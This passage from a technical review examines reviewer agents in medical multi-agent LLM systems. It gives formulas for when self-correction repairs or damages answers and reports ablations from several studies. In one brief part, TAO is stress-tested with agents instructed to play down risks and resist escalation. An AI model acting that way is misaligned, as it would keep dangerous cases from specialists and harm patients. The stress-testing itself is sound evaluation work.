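A reviewer may focus on the finished answer. *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes one in MDTeamGPT, a system that simulates a consultation among specialists. Its "Safety and Ethics Reviewer" checks and refines the final outcome and removes harmful or unethical suggestions. A reviewer that reads only the outcome can spot a dangerous drug named in it, but cannot find a value that the decider's summary left out. If the summary of the woman's case is "DECAF score 3, high risk", the reviewer cannot tell from it that there is an old letter about her heart. Giving the reviewer the original record makes it possible to find such omissions, but the reviewer then has to read the record more carefully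 than the executor did.

Many pipelines use one model for every role, which takes little work to set up. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a single model plays five roles, one of which is to audit the answer using web searches. Using a different model as the reviewer takes more work, but it may make different mistakes. *PathWISE* (2026), a system that turns flowcharts for cancer triage into computer code, uses a compiler as its critic instead of a language model. The compiler is a program that rejects code with undefined terms or broken grammar. The paper argues that a language-model critic can make the same false statements as the agents it checks. A compiler won't do that, but it will accept well-formed code that sends a patient to the wrong clinic.

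Reviewers also differ in what they can do about an error. RiskAgent's reviewer returns the work to an agent that may repeat its mistake. MDTeamGPT's reviewer can rewrite the outcome itself, which avoids that problem, but nothing checks its final changes unless another agent reads them. A reviewer can also choose among several answers or pass a difficult case to someone with more expertise.

### Passing a case upward

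*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes TAO, a system that rates the risk in a medical case or request and recommends what to do. The researchers, several of whom had also worked on MDAgents, modelled it on hospitals, where a nurse can call a physician and a physician can call a specialist.

A recruiter agent first lists the specialties that the case needs. A router agent then assigns each specialist to one of three tiers. Tier 1 has up to three agents and does a quick screening, tier 2 has up to two and does a specialist review, and tier 3 has a single agent for the most complex cases. Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case for up to three turns and agree on a joint flag. The rule for moving up is:

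escalate = (any agent flags the case OR the tier jointly flags it) AND the next tier accepts it

The next tier can refuse an escalation and send back feedback. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the escalations from tier 1, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those from tier 2. A final agent reads the case, all the opinions and summaries of the discussions, and writes the assessment. Its instructions are to weigh the opinions by tier, confidence and quality of reasoning instead of averaging them.

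Under this rule, one agent can escalate a case even if two others find no problem. But if every tier 1 agent notes the woman's normal heart rhythm and overlooks the letter, the case isn't escalated and the specialists never see it. Only the final agent could still find the letter, because its prompt includes the case itself. TAO also keeps the same team throughout, so if the recruiter didn't include a cardiologist, escalation won't add one.

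The experiments are consistent with tier 1 being the weak point. With the strongest model in tier 1 and weaker ones above, TAO was nearly as safe as with the strongest model in every tier. The opposite order, which resembles a hospital with its most experienced people at the top, did worse. Removing all tier 1 agents also lowered the safety score more than removing tier 2 or tier 3. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the first screening matters most, but they removed three agents from tier 1 and only one from tier 3, so the number of agents may explain part of the difference.

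Other ablations had smaller effects. The three-tier design scored a little over 3% higher than designs with every agent in the same tier. Discussion within and between tiers raised the score from 4.81 to 4.93 on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues also added agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. TAO's score fell as they added more of these agents, but stayed above those of MDAgents and MedAgents.

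The tests of discussion and of removing tiers used MedSafetyBench, a set of unethical or unsafe medical requests that a system should refuse or answer safely. Kim and colleagues define its score as harmfulness, so lower scores should be safer, but they treat higher scores as better in their tables. They presumably reversed the scale. A system that is good at refusing to disclose a patient's records may not be good at noticing a missed diagnosis.

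With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TAO came first on all five safety benchmarks in the study. Its largest lead was on medical triage, where it scored 62.0%, compared with 57.1% for the next-best methods. Each triage question asks for the choice that fits a given ethical attribute, such as fairness, so even this benchmark did not test clinical accuracy in the usual sense. With two other models, TAO did not lead on MedSafetyBench.

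TAO's accuracy on triage rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six and then declined slightly with larger teams, while simple majority voting levelled off near 63%. The comparison favours TAO, because Kim and colleagues tried different arrangements of tiers for each team size and reported the best. On a sample of cases, TAO took 19 seconds, compared with 4 for a single direct answer, and cost about six times as much, though still only about a tenth of a cent per case.

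TAO can also ask for a human. Surprisingly, the final agent tended to be more confident when it did. This may be because the confidence score refers to the risk rating, and an agent that is sure a case is critical has good reason to call a doctor. An agent that confidently but wrongly rates a case as low risk has no such reason, so these requests do not protect against a risk that all the agents underestimate.

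In a small study, six doctors made their own decisions on 20 triage cases and then commented on TAO's. TAO was right in 8 cases (40%) by itself and in 12 (60%) after it received the doctors' feedback, and none of its right answers became wrong. The doctors' own decisions were right 51.8% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues don't report how TAO does on a second attempt without feedback, so it is unclear how many of the four corrections came from the comments. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether human oversight was necessary, but hardly at all on how far they could trust TAO to have dealt with the main safety risks.

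### Critics that can't change sides

In most panel designs, agents can persuade each other. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) don't let agents change their positions in *UCAgents*, a system that answers questions about medical images such as chest x-rays and tissue slides. They argue that in an open debate, an agent that has read the image correctly may give in to a mistaken majority or a well-phrased argument.

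Two copies of a model answer the question separately. If they agree, a reviewer receives the image, the question and both copies' reports. It looks over the image, checks that each claim matches something visible and that the reports omit nothing important, and then makes its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis matches the copies' answer, the system releases the answer.

If the copies disagree, or the reviewer reaches a different diagnosis, the case goes to two critics and a leader. Each critic looks for reasons one of the two competing answers could be wrong. The leader asks each critic one question, reads the replies and picks an answer. The leader can make a new diagnosis if both answers look unsound.

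Because the reviewer has the image, it can find a feature that both reports left out. In the woman's case, the equivalent would be opening her chest x-ray instead of relying on the executor's entry for consolidation. Having the image won't help if the model can't recognise the feature, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't supply medical knowledge that the underlying model lacks.

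On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue slides, UCAgents with GPT-4 scored 71.3%, compared with 65.3% for MDAgents and 57.9% for GPT-4 alone. Answers that passed every check, meaning both copies and the reviewer agreed, were right 73.5% of the time.

The reviewer's objections still picked out harder questions. A single agent correctly answered 61.4% of the questions on which the reviewer confirmed the copies' answer, but only 43.0% of those on which it objected. After an objection, the critics and leader answered 62.4% of the questions correctly.

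Feng and colleagues ran their ablation with LLaVA-7B, a small open model, on questions about radiology images. The full pipeline was 61.0% accurate. Accuracy fell to 57.5% without the reviewer, and to 53.1% when the critics were told to defend the answers instead of attacking them. It fell furthest without the leader's questions, to 45.4%, about the same as the model alone. That drop is surprisingly large given that the leader asks each critic only one question, and the test would be worth repeating with a stronger model.

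Limiting the conversation also saves money. With GPT-4, UCAgents cost 4.5 cents per question, MDAgents 37.5 cents and a single agent 0.9 cents.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A single verdict of RIGHT or WRONG is too coarse for an answer that is partly correct. In *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers judge each claim separately. CHORAL uses phone-sensor data and weekly questionnaires to predict whether a person's depression, anxiety, stress and sleep problems will be high or low in about two weeks.

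A patient agent summarises the data. Four domain agents, one for each problem, interpret the summary independently, and an orchestrator agent combines their interpretations into one assessment. Each domain agent then reviews the claims about its own domain. It can confirm a claim, qualify it as only partly supported, or reject it as contradicted by the evidence. It also lists anything important the orchestrator left out or oversimplified. The orchestrator revises the assessment, and the cycle can run for up to three rounds.

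This arrangement is well suited to catching errors that arise when one agent summarises another's work. Suppose the sleep agent describes a week of short nights as probably temporary, and the orchestrator reports "worsening sleep". The sleep agent can compare this with its original finding and object. But it is badly placed to find mistakes in its own interpretation, and it doesn't check the patient agent's summary against the raw data.

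In CHORAL, a domain agent can request more data from the record only when it predicts a change from the person's current state. Ordinary program code then retrieves the data. A prediction of "no change" gets less checking, even though an agent that had overlooked a deterioration would predict no change.

When the record doesn't contain the answer to a question, such as why someone has stopped going out, CHORAL passes the question to the clinician, which RiskAgent's executor can't do.

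Koh and colleagues tested CHORAL on data from 74 college students. The full version detected 40% of the changes from low to high and gave false alerts in 14.4% of the cases that stayed low. Without the orchestrator and the review of its claims, the system detected 46% of the changes and gave false alerts in 20.7% of the cases that stayed low. Combining and reviewing the domain agents' views therefore prevented some false alerts but also caused the system to miss more deteriorations. The researchers removed both steps together, so the results don't show how much of this was due to review. The full system made about 16 model calls per case, while a single-agent version made fewer than 4.

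In a separate study, 22 psychiatry clinicians compared reports from CHORAL and from the single agent. They rated CHORAL higher for helping them identify alternative interpretations (5.4 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Several found the disagreements between agents useful because they showed which part of the assessment to check against the patient's data. Koh and colleagues warn that agreement between CHORAL's agents is not independent confirmation, because they all run on GPT-5-mini. Even so, one clinician said they probably wouldn't read every exchange, but felt a little more comfortable using the answer just knowing the agents had checked it from several angles.

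## When a review step raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Review doesn't always make an answer more likely to be right, though the clinician who felt more comfortable because CHORAL's agents had checked each other's work assumed that it did. A reviewer can get a wrong answer corrected, but it can also object to a right answer and cause the system to replace it with a wrong one. The net effect depends on how accurate the decider was before review, what share of its wrong answers are corrected, and what share of its right answers are replaced.

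### The effect of one review

Five quantities determine the result:

- p is the accuracy before review.
- s is the chance that the reviewer flags a wrong answer.
- r is the chance that the system repairs a wrong answer after the reviewer flags it.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the reviewer flags a right answer.
- d is the chance that the system damages a right answer after a false alarm.

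Review turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability sr, the repair rate. It turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability fd, the damage rate. Therefore:

new accuracy = p(1 − fd) + (1 − p)sr

Suppose the reviewer flags half of the wrong answers and the system repairs half of those, so s and r are both 0.5. The reviewer also flags 10% of the right answers, and the system damages 30% of those. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients for two deciders, one that is right 72% of the time and one that is right 95%.

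| | Decider at 72% | Decider at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 280 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 | 25 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 70 | 12.5 |
| Right answers flagged | 72 | 95 |
| Right answers damaged | 21.6 | 28.5 |
| Accuracy after review | 76.8% | 93.4% |

The same reviewer helps the weaker decider and harms the stronger one, which leaves it few errors to repair and many right answers to damage. Accuracy stays the same when repairs equal damage, or (1 − p)sr = p·fd. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

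p = sr / (sr + fd)

Here that is 0.25/0.28, or about 89%. Deciders below 89% gain from this reviewer and deciders above it lose.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same rule in another form. Review raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than p/(1 − p) times the damage rate, where p is the decider's accuracy. That multiplier is 3 when the decider is 75% accurate and 19 when it is 95% accurate. At 95%, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5%, lowers accuracy even if the system repairs every error. A strong decider therefore needs a reviewer that seldom raises false alarms. In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 4% would raise the break-even point to just over 95%.

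### Measured rates of repair and damage

Early studies mostly reported accuracy before and after review, which isn't enough to calculate these rates. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes got worse. In one of its tests, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school maths problems correctly at first and 183 after reviewing its own work. Reitich points out that the review may have repaired nothing and damaged 8 correct answers, or repaired all 9 errors and damaged 17 correct answers. A designer would respond differently in the second case, because that reviewer is excellent at finding errors and mainly needs to change fewer correct answers.

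Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often 29 open models repaired wrong answers and damaged right ones when they revised without new information. Revision raises accuracy only when a model starts below its break-even point, the accuracy at which repairs and damage cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers to school maths problems and damaged 19% of its right ones, which put its break-even point at about 65%. It started at 17% accuracy and gained 25.5 points. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short texts, also repaired 35% and damaged only 5%, but it lost 1.1 points because it started at 89%, slightly above its break-even point of about 87%.

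Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Self-correction can lower accuracy even in newer, stronger models. Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* tested repeated self-correction on maths and reasoning questions. o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, but GPT-5 lost accuracy. Models avoided a loss only if they changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it cut this rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

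Self-review works best when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, because the model can test its solution against each condition. Every model improved, and none changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all puzzles. On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that figure reached 13.25% of all questions. On one multiple-choice set, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy barely moved, from 35.0% to 34.5%.

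Some tasks in a clinical pipeline are easier to check than others. It is easy to check that a DECAF score adds up to 4, but harder to check whether a vague sentence in an old letter counts as a past episode of atrial fibrillation.

The closest medical evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026), in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reviewed their own answers up to ten times. On US licensing exam questions, GPT-4o rose from 87.8% to 88.8% and the smaller model from 74.8% to 76.0%. On questions about research abstracts, GPT-4o fell from 70.8% to 69.0% and the smaller model from 71.6% to 69.6%. GPT-4o improved only on the set where it started out more accurate, so a low starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain. This is consistent with the formula, because the repair and damage rates can differ between the two sets of questions.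 The changes are small, and both models are now old.

### Finding an error and fixing it

The repair rate can be low even when the reviewer is good at spotting errors, because it also depends on whether the revised answer is correct. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised wrong answers to one set of questions roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but accuracy hardly changed. Even when the researchers used the answer key to guide revision, the models repaired as few as 17% of wrong answers in some tests, while a random new guess would have repaired 33%.

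A reviewer can also accept too many wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If the system then corrected half of the flagged wrong answers and made 30% of the flagged right answers wrong, as in the example above, the break-even point would be about 87%.

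Telling a reviewer to be stricter doesn't necessarily help, because the reviewer may also flag more right answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found that prompting a model to correct more wrong answers also made it keep fewer right ones. Zhang compared five review instructions on the yes-or-no questions, using the same initial answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording did the least harm. More forceful instructions to switch answers increased damage to right answers more than correction of wrong ones.

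A pipeline can also review only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained a program to decide whether to ask for a revision, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For another model, revising everything would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the program kept all of the model's first answers. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the test data was not used to tune the program.

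### Repeated rounds

Suppose a system reviews every answer again in every round and the rates stay constant. If p₀ is the accuracy before review, the accuracy after t rounds is:

pₜ = p* + (1 − sr − fd)ᵗ (p₀ − p*), where p* = sr / (sr + fd)

The limit p* equals the break-even point, which is 89.3% in the example. Each round closes 28% of the remaining gap between current accuracy and this limit, so accuracy approaches 89.3% but never crosses it. The decider that started at 72% reaches 80.3% after two rounds and 85.9% after five. The one that started at 95% falls to 92.2% after two rounds and 90.4% after five.

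Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it with eight models on eight datasets. They measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy, which approached the limit without passing it.

RiskAgent's loop, by contrast, stops when the reviewer accepts an answer. Most right answers are therefore reviewed only once, but any wrong answer that the reviewer accepts is final. With the example's rates and no limit on attempts, such a loop would end at 79.6% accuracy for the weaker decider and 94.6% for the stronger one. Stopping at acceptance avoids most of the stronger decider's accuracy loss but gives up much of the weaker decider's possible gain.

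Both calculations assume that the reviewer has the same chance of catching an error each time. In practice, the errors that survive one review tend to be those the reviewer is prone to miss. If the reviewer reads "his left arm went weak" and doesn't identify a possible transient ischaemic attack, it will probably miss it again on a second reading.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how much less reliable a series of checks becomes when the checks tend to miss the same errors. In its example, half of the initial answers are right, and the system releases only those that pass all five checks. Each check catches 70% of errors on average and never rejects a right answer. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the released answers would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, 95.3% would be right, so the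 share of released answers that are wrong would be about 20 times as high.

More checks can make the released answers less accurate if the reviewer also rejects right ones. Han gives a theoretical case in which a reviewer accepts, on average, 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so one check improves accuracy. But if more of the wrong answers than the right ones almost always pass, a long series of checks removes right answers faster than it removes those errors.

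In experiments, too, extra rounds soon stop helping. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), repeated rounds did not consistently raise accuracy, whether the models wrote free text or chose from fixed options. Zhan and colleagues found that accuracy on medical questions usually settled after a few rounds. GPT-4o accepted its first answer without a second attempt more than 85% of the time on each set of questions.

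### When the reviewer shares the decider's errors

Suppose the reviewer would make 60% of the decider's errors itself and so misses them, but flags 80% of the rest. It then catches only 32% of the decider's errors (0.4 × 0.8). With the other rates unchanged, review raises the decider's accuracy from 72% to 74.3% instead of 76.8%, and the break-even point drops from 89% to 84%.

Repeating the review can't remove the shared errors. Even if repeated review caught every other error and never rejected a right answer, 168 of the original 280 wrong answers would still pass, along with all 720 right ones. At most 81% of the released answers would be right.

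This reviewer could look much better in a test with planted errors, because it would catch 80% of them if the researchers planted only the kind it can detect. Han therefore recommends measuring a reviewer on errors that the decider itself made. The choice of reviewer matters too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, or when they are individually more accurate.

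A stronger decider can also make the reviewer's job harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 reviewer models with 15 models that produced answers. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while stronger models built consistent arguments on an early mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models' errors are also harder to repair. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and most of the rest required rethinking the problem. So when a designer upgrades the decider, p rises while s and r may fall, and a reviewer that raised accuracy with the old decider may lower it with the new one.

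### Counting severe errors separately

Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose 28 of the weaker decider's 280 wrong answers are dangerous, meaning they could cause severe harm. Review might correct 70 minor errors, such as badly rounded percentages, but replace 22 right answers with wrong ones, 5 of them dangerous. Accuracy would rise from 72% to almost 77%, but the number of dangerous answers would rise from 28 to 33.

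A reviewer agent checking a medical answer may miss omissions. For example, it may correct the format of a stroke-risk estimate but overlook that the answer should have recommended an anticoagulant.

Zhang uses a weight, λ, for how much worse it is to damage a right answer than to leave a wrong one unrepaired. The break-even point becomes sr/(sr + λfd). If damage is three times as bad, the break-even point in the running example falls from 89% to about 74%, and the weaker decider barely benefits. Zhang's experiments used only λ = 1, so they don't show how the models would compare under a higher weight. Even the weighted formula doesn't count the harm of replacing a mild error with a dangerous one, because accuracy stays the same.

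### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A flag can send the case to a doctor instead of triggering another attempt by the same system. Researchers then measure coverage and risk. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers and risk as the share of those answers that are wrong.

With the original reviewer, which catches half of all errors and flags 10% of right answers, the 95% decider would answer 88% of cases and be right in 97.2% of them. This reviewer lowered the decider's accuracy when the system acted on every flag, but now raises it because a false alarm takes up a doctor's time instead of damaging the answer. The extra work is considerable, since 95 of the 120 cases sent to a doctor in every 1,000 already had the right answer. The 72% decider would answer 78.8% of cases and be right in 82.2% of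 them.

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) measured this trade-off for a system that classifies clinical text. The system was wrong on 21% of cases when it answered all of them, and on 13% when it answered only the 80% it was most confident about. It would therefore have been wrong on about half of the cases it left out, compared with about a fifth of cases chosen at random.

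A reviewer that gives a verdict on every answer is no help in choosing these cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians declined to judge more answers as the questions got harder, while the two models whose ratings best matched theirs rated every answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also distinguishes asking for more information from passing the case to a clinician. If the woman with COPD has no pH value on record, the system should ask whether anyone has measured it. If two notes conflict about her past heart rhythm, a doctor may have to decide which is right.

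### What a study has to report

To show whether review helps, a study has to record whether each answer was right before and after review, and whether the reviewer flagged it. It should then report the following.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Misses | Wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, as a share of all wrong answers |
| False alarms | Right answers that the reviewer flags, as a share of all right answers |
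| Repairs | Wrong answers that become right, as a share of all wrong answers |
| Damage | Right answers that become wrong, as a share of all right answers |
| Equal-compute comparison | Accuracy with review, against accuracy when the system spends the same computation on extra attempts |
| Severity | Misses, repairs and damage for mild, moderate and severe errors separately |

If the system can hand cases over, the study should also report coverage and how many of those cases would have been wrong.

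Comparing methods at equal compute can reverse a result. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared review methods with asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, using the same amount of generated text. The tests used maths problems and small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, it did worse than repeated sampling, although many of the differences were small enough to be chance. One method was supposed to retry whenever the model judged its answer wrong, but the smallest model judged every answer right, so the method never retried. The model's miss rate was therefore 100%, which a log of missed errors would have shown immediately.

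Results for other multi-agent designs are more mixed. *PACE* (2026) cites one set of comparisons at similar compute in which debate between agents beat repeated sampling by 1.3 points. In another set it cites, debate scored an average of 3.1 points lower than a simple majority vote.

The rates also depend on the system and the cases used to measure them. Reitich gave one model another's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and asked it to solve them again. Llama 3.2 repaired 32 answers and damaged 114 after seeing Mistral's solutions, while Mistral repaired 263 and damaged 10 after seeing Llama's. Rates averaged over easy and hard problems also predicted accuracy poorly when the mix of problems changed. A hospital whose patients are sicker than those the system was tested on would need to measure the rates again.

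Testing whether review helps an accurate decider takes many cases, because the decider makes few errors for the reviewer to find. A decider with 95% accuracy gets only 10 of 200 cases wrong. If review repairs 5 of those, the 95% confidence interval for the repair rate runs from about 19% to 81%. With a damage rate of 3%, the break-even accuracy could then be anywhere from 86% to 96%. That range includes the decider's own 95%, so the test can't establish whether review helps or harms it.

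## Experiments with and without the review step

RiskAgent made many errors without its reviewer. It answered 72.00% of MedRisk's qualitative questions and 65.58% of the quantitative ones correctly. With the reviewer, it reached 78.34% and 76.33%. The test set has about 1,235 questions of each type, so it answered roughly 78 more qualitative and 133 more quantitative questions correctly. Both gains are much larger than the variation between runs of the full system, which had a standard deviation of under one percentage point.

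### Which errors RiskAgent's reviewer removes

Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy at two earlier stages, so readers can calculate what share of the errors disappeared at each.

| Stage and question type | Errors without the reviewer | Errors with the reviewer | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the calculator, qualitative | 15.50% | 7.06% | 54% |
| Choosing the calculator, quantitative | 11.85% | 2.11% | 82% |
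| Extracting the values, qualitative | 37.83% | 31.98% | 15% |
| Extracting the values, quantitative | 37.09% | 28.81% | 22% |
| Final answer, qualitative | 28.00% | 21.66% | 23% |
| Final answer, quantitative | 34.42% | 23.67% | 31% |

The reviewer helped most with the parts of the task that the system already handled best. It would probably catch the decider choosing a pneumonia score for the woman with COPD, but it would be much less likely to catch the executor overlooking the old letter about her heart.

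The modest improvement in extraction may come almost entirely from the executor using the right calculator more often, rather than from the reviewer catching misread values. Different calculators need different values, so Liu and colleagues may have counted extraction as wrong whenever the calculator was wrong, though they don't explain how they scored those cases. If they did, review barely changed how often the executor extracted the right values when it had the right calculator. The rate went from 73.6% to 73.2% for qualitative questions and from 71.4% to 72.7% for quantitative ones.

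The test also makes a wrong calculator easy to spot. Some questions include the name of the required score, so the reviewer only has to compare it with the name of the calculator. The reviewer also sees four answer options, which a doctor's question wouldn't include. If the calculator returns 22% and the options are 5%, 31%, 50% and 70%, something has probably gone wrong.

### What the RiskAgent ablation leaves open

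Liu and colleagues trained the reviewer on questions from the same benchmark, so its training covered the calculators it later checked. They ran the ablation only on MedRisk and only with the 8-billion-parameter model, so the reviewer's contribution to the GPT-4o version's results on MedCalc-Bench is unknown.

The paper also doesn't report whether the version without a reviewer had the same training as the full system. The ablation starts with the untrained LLaMA-3-8B and ends with the trained system, but the two versions in between could be trained or untrained. If the version with only a decider and an executor was untrained, the gains of 6 and 11 points combine the effect of adding a reviewer with the effect of training the other two agents.

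Extra computation is another possible explanation. One pass through the four stages takes four model calls, while a system with a reviewer and three attempts can make up to 15. Liu and colleagues don't report a fair control, which would run the four stages three times without a reviewer (12 calls) and choose the most common answer.

They also don't report false alarms or damage, meaning right answers that review made wrong. Out of 1,000 qualitative questions, the system got 720 right before review and 783 after, which could mean 63 repairs and no damage, or 163 repairs and 100 damaged answers. In the second case, the break-even point would be only about 81%, so review would lower accuracy if the system already got more than that share right. Damage on that scale is plausible, since Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, found that models often abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong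 advice that contains no new clinical evidence.

### A reviewer that also proposes diagnoses

In *HeartAgent*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed only the reviewer from a system that diagnoses heart disease. In the full system, a specialist agent lists likely diagnoses, and a reviewer can add or remove diagnoses or revise the reasons given for them. A generalist agent suggests diagnoses from outside cardiology. The specialist then rechecks and ranks the combined list.

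On 200 hospital cases, removing the reviewer lowered the accuracy of the top three diagnoses by an average of 4.9% and the score for explanations by 11.5%. Most percentages in the paper are relative changes. If these are too, accuracy fell by roughly three percentage points.

However, this reviewer also adds diagnoses of its own. One published example is the case of a 66-year-old woman whose kidneys were leaking protein. The specialist had already listed two of the three reference diagnoses, systemic amyloidosis and restrictive cardiomyopathy. The reviewer deleted a wrong diagnosis, hypertensive heart disease, but added three others that weren't on the reference list. The specialist then rechecked the list and removed two of those. The generalist supplied the third reference diagnosis, kidney damage from diabetes.

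Removing such a reviewer takes away a source of ideas as well as a check. The larger effect on explanations makes sense because the reviewer in this example helped most by adding evidence for diagnoses the specialist already had.

### Teams of models on specialist consultations

The NOHARM benchmark is closer to clinical work because its cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist answers from the patient's records. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care, chose ten cases in each of ten specialties, and changed details to keep the patients anonymous. These 100 cases and ten altered versions of each make up the 1,100 tasks.

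Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for the cases. Wu and colleagues merged the duplicates, and physicians rated the remaining 4,249 actions. Another language model, the grader, matched each answer to these actions. Its judgments agreed with physicians' about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other.

The main score combines precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the answer recommends. Both give more weight to actions with more serious consequences: 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. The combined score is:

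F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation needs an anticoagulant, a kidney test and a follow-up appointment, and physicians rated the harm of omitting them as severe, moderate and mild. An answer that omits only the appointment has a recall of 32/33, or 97%, while one that omits only the anticoagulant has a recall of 9/33, or 27%. If neither answer recommends anything inappropriate, their F1 scores are 98% and 43%.

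Wu and colleagues built teams from high-scoring OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in three ways:

- In self-review, a model revised its own answer.
- In a serial chain, a different model revised the answer.
- In a parallel ensemble, several models answered separately and a final model combined their answers.

Each later agent received everything that the earlier agents had read and written.

Among teams of the same size with the same final reviewer, those in which the reviewer checked another model's work scored 2.6 points higher overall than those in which it checked its own. Extra model calls can't easily explain this difference, since the teams were the same size, so it is good evidence that review by a different model helps more than self-review.

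The choice of final reviewer mattered more than whether the team mixed models. Some teams scored below the best single model, and Wu and colleagues warn against combining models without considering their order or relative strength. A weak final reviewer can remove good advice given by a stronger model.

In the experiments on TAO, by contrast, the strongest model was most useful in the first tier. This may be because TAO's upper tiers receive only escalated cases, while the last model in a serial chain reads every case and writes the final answer.

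Reviewers on the NOHARM benchmark can also add missing advice themselves, which RiskAgent's reviewer can't do. This is a large advantage because most severe errors on NOHARM are omissions. The scores may exaggerate the clinical benefit, though, because a reviewer can raise them just by spelling out actions that the first answer implied.

The 2.6-point difference is also in F1, which doesn't measure how many patients are at risk. Adding one anticoagulant could affect recall as much as adding two dozen follow-up appointments. Wu and colleagues don't report how many good recommendations the reviewers removed, or how a team compares with its best member answering the same question several times.

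### Checking an answer for consistency

A review step can also adjust the system's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. Martinez (2026) tested such a step in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model answers a multiple-choice question as a specialist, explains its reasoning and states its confidence. It then writes four questions about factual claims in the explanation and answers each one twice, with and without seeing the explanation. A program compares the two answers by counting the words they share.

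If C is the original confidence and I is the share of the four questions on which the answers disagree, the new confidence is:

S = C × (1 − I)

A specialist that is 90% confident and disagrees with itself on one question in four ends up at 67.5%.

Martinez compared one specialist with four, each with and without this verification. With four specialists, the system adds up the confidence behind each option and picks the one with the highest total. The table gives the results for 250 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, chosen mainly because the specialists disagreed about them.

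| System | Right answers | Average confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 136 (54.4%) | 89.9% | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist with verification | 136 (54.4%) | 42.4% | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 143 (57.2%) | 90.5% | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists with verification | 148 (59.2%) | 56.9% | 0.091 | 0.630 |

To measure calibration error, Martinez sorted the answers into five groups by confidence: 0–20%, 20–40% and so on. In each group, the error is the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The overall figure averages these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

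calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. The single specialist's stated confidence averaged 89.9%, but 54.4% of its answers were right. The difference equals its calibration error of 0.355.

Verification halved the single specialist's calibration error but left its accuracy unchanged, because with only one specialist there was no other answer to choose. The specialist's confidence had been far too high, and verification made it too low, at 42.4% for answers that were right 54.4% of the time.

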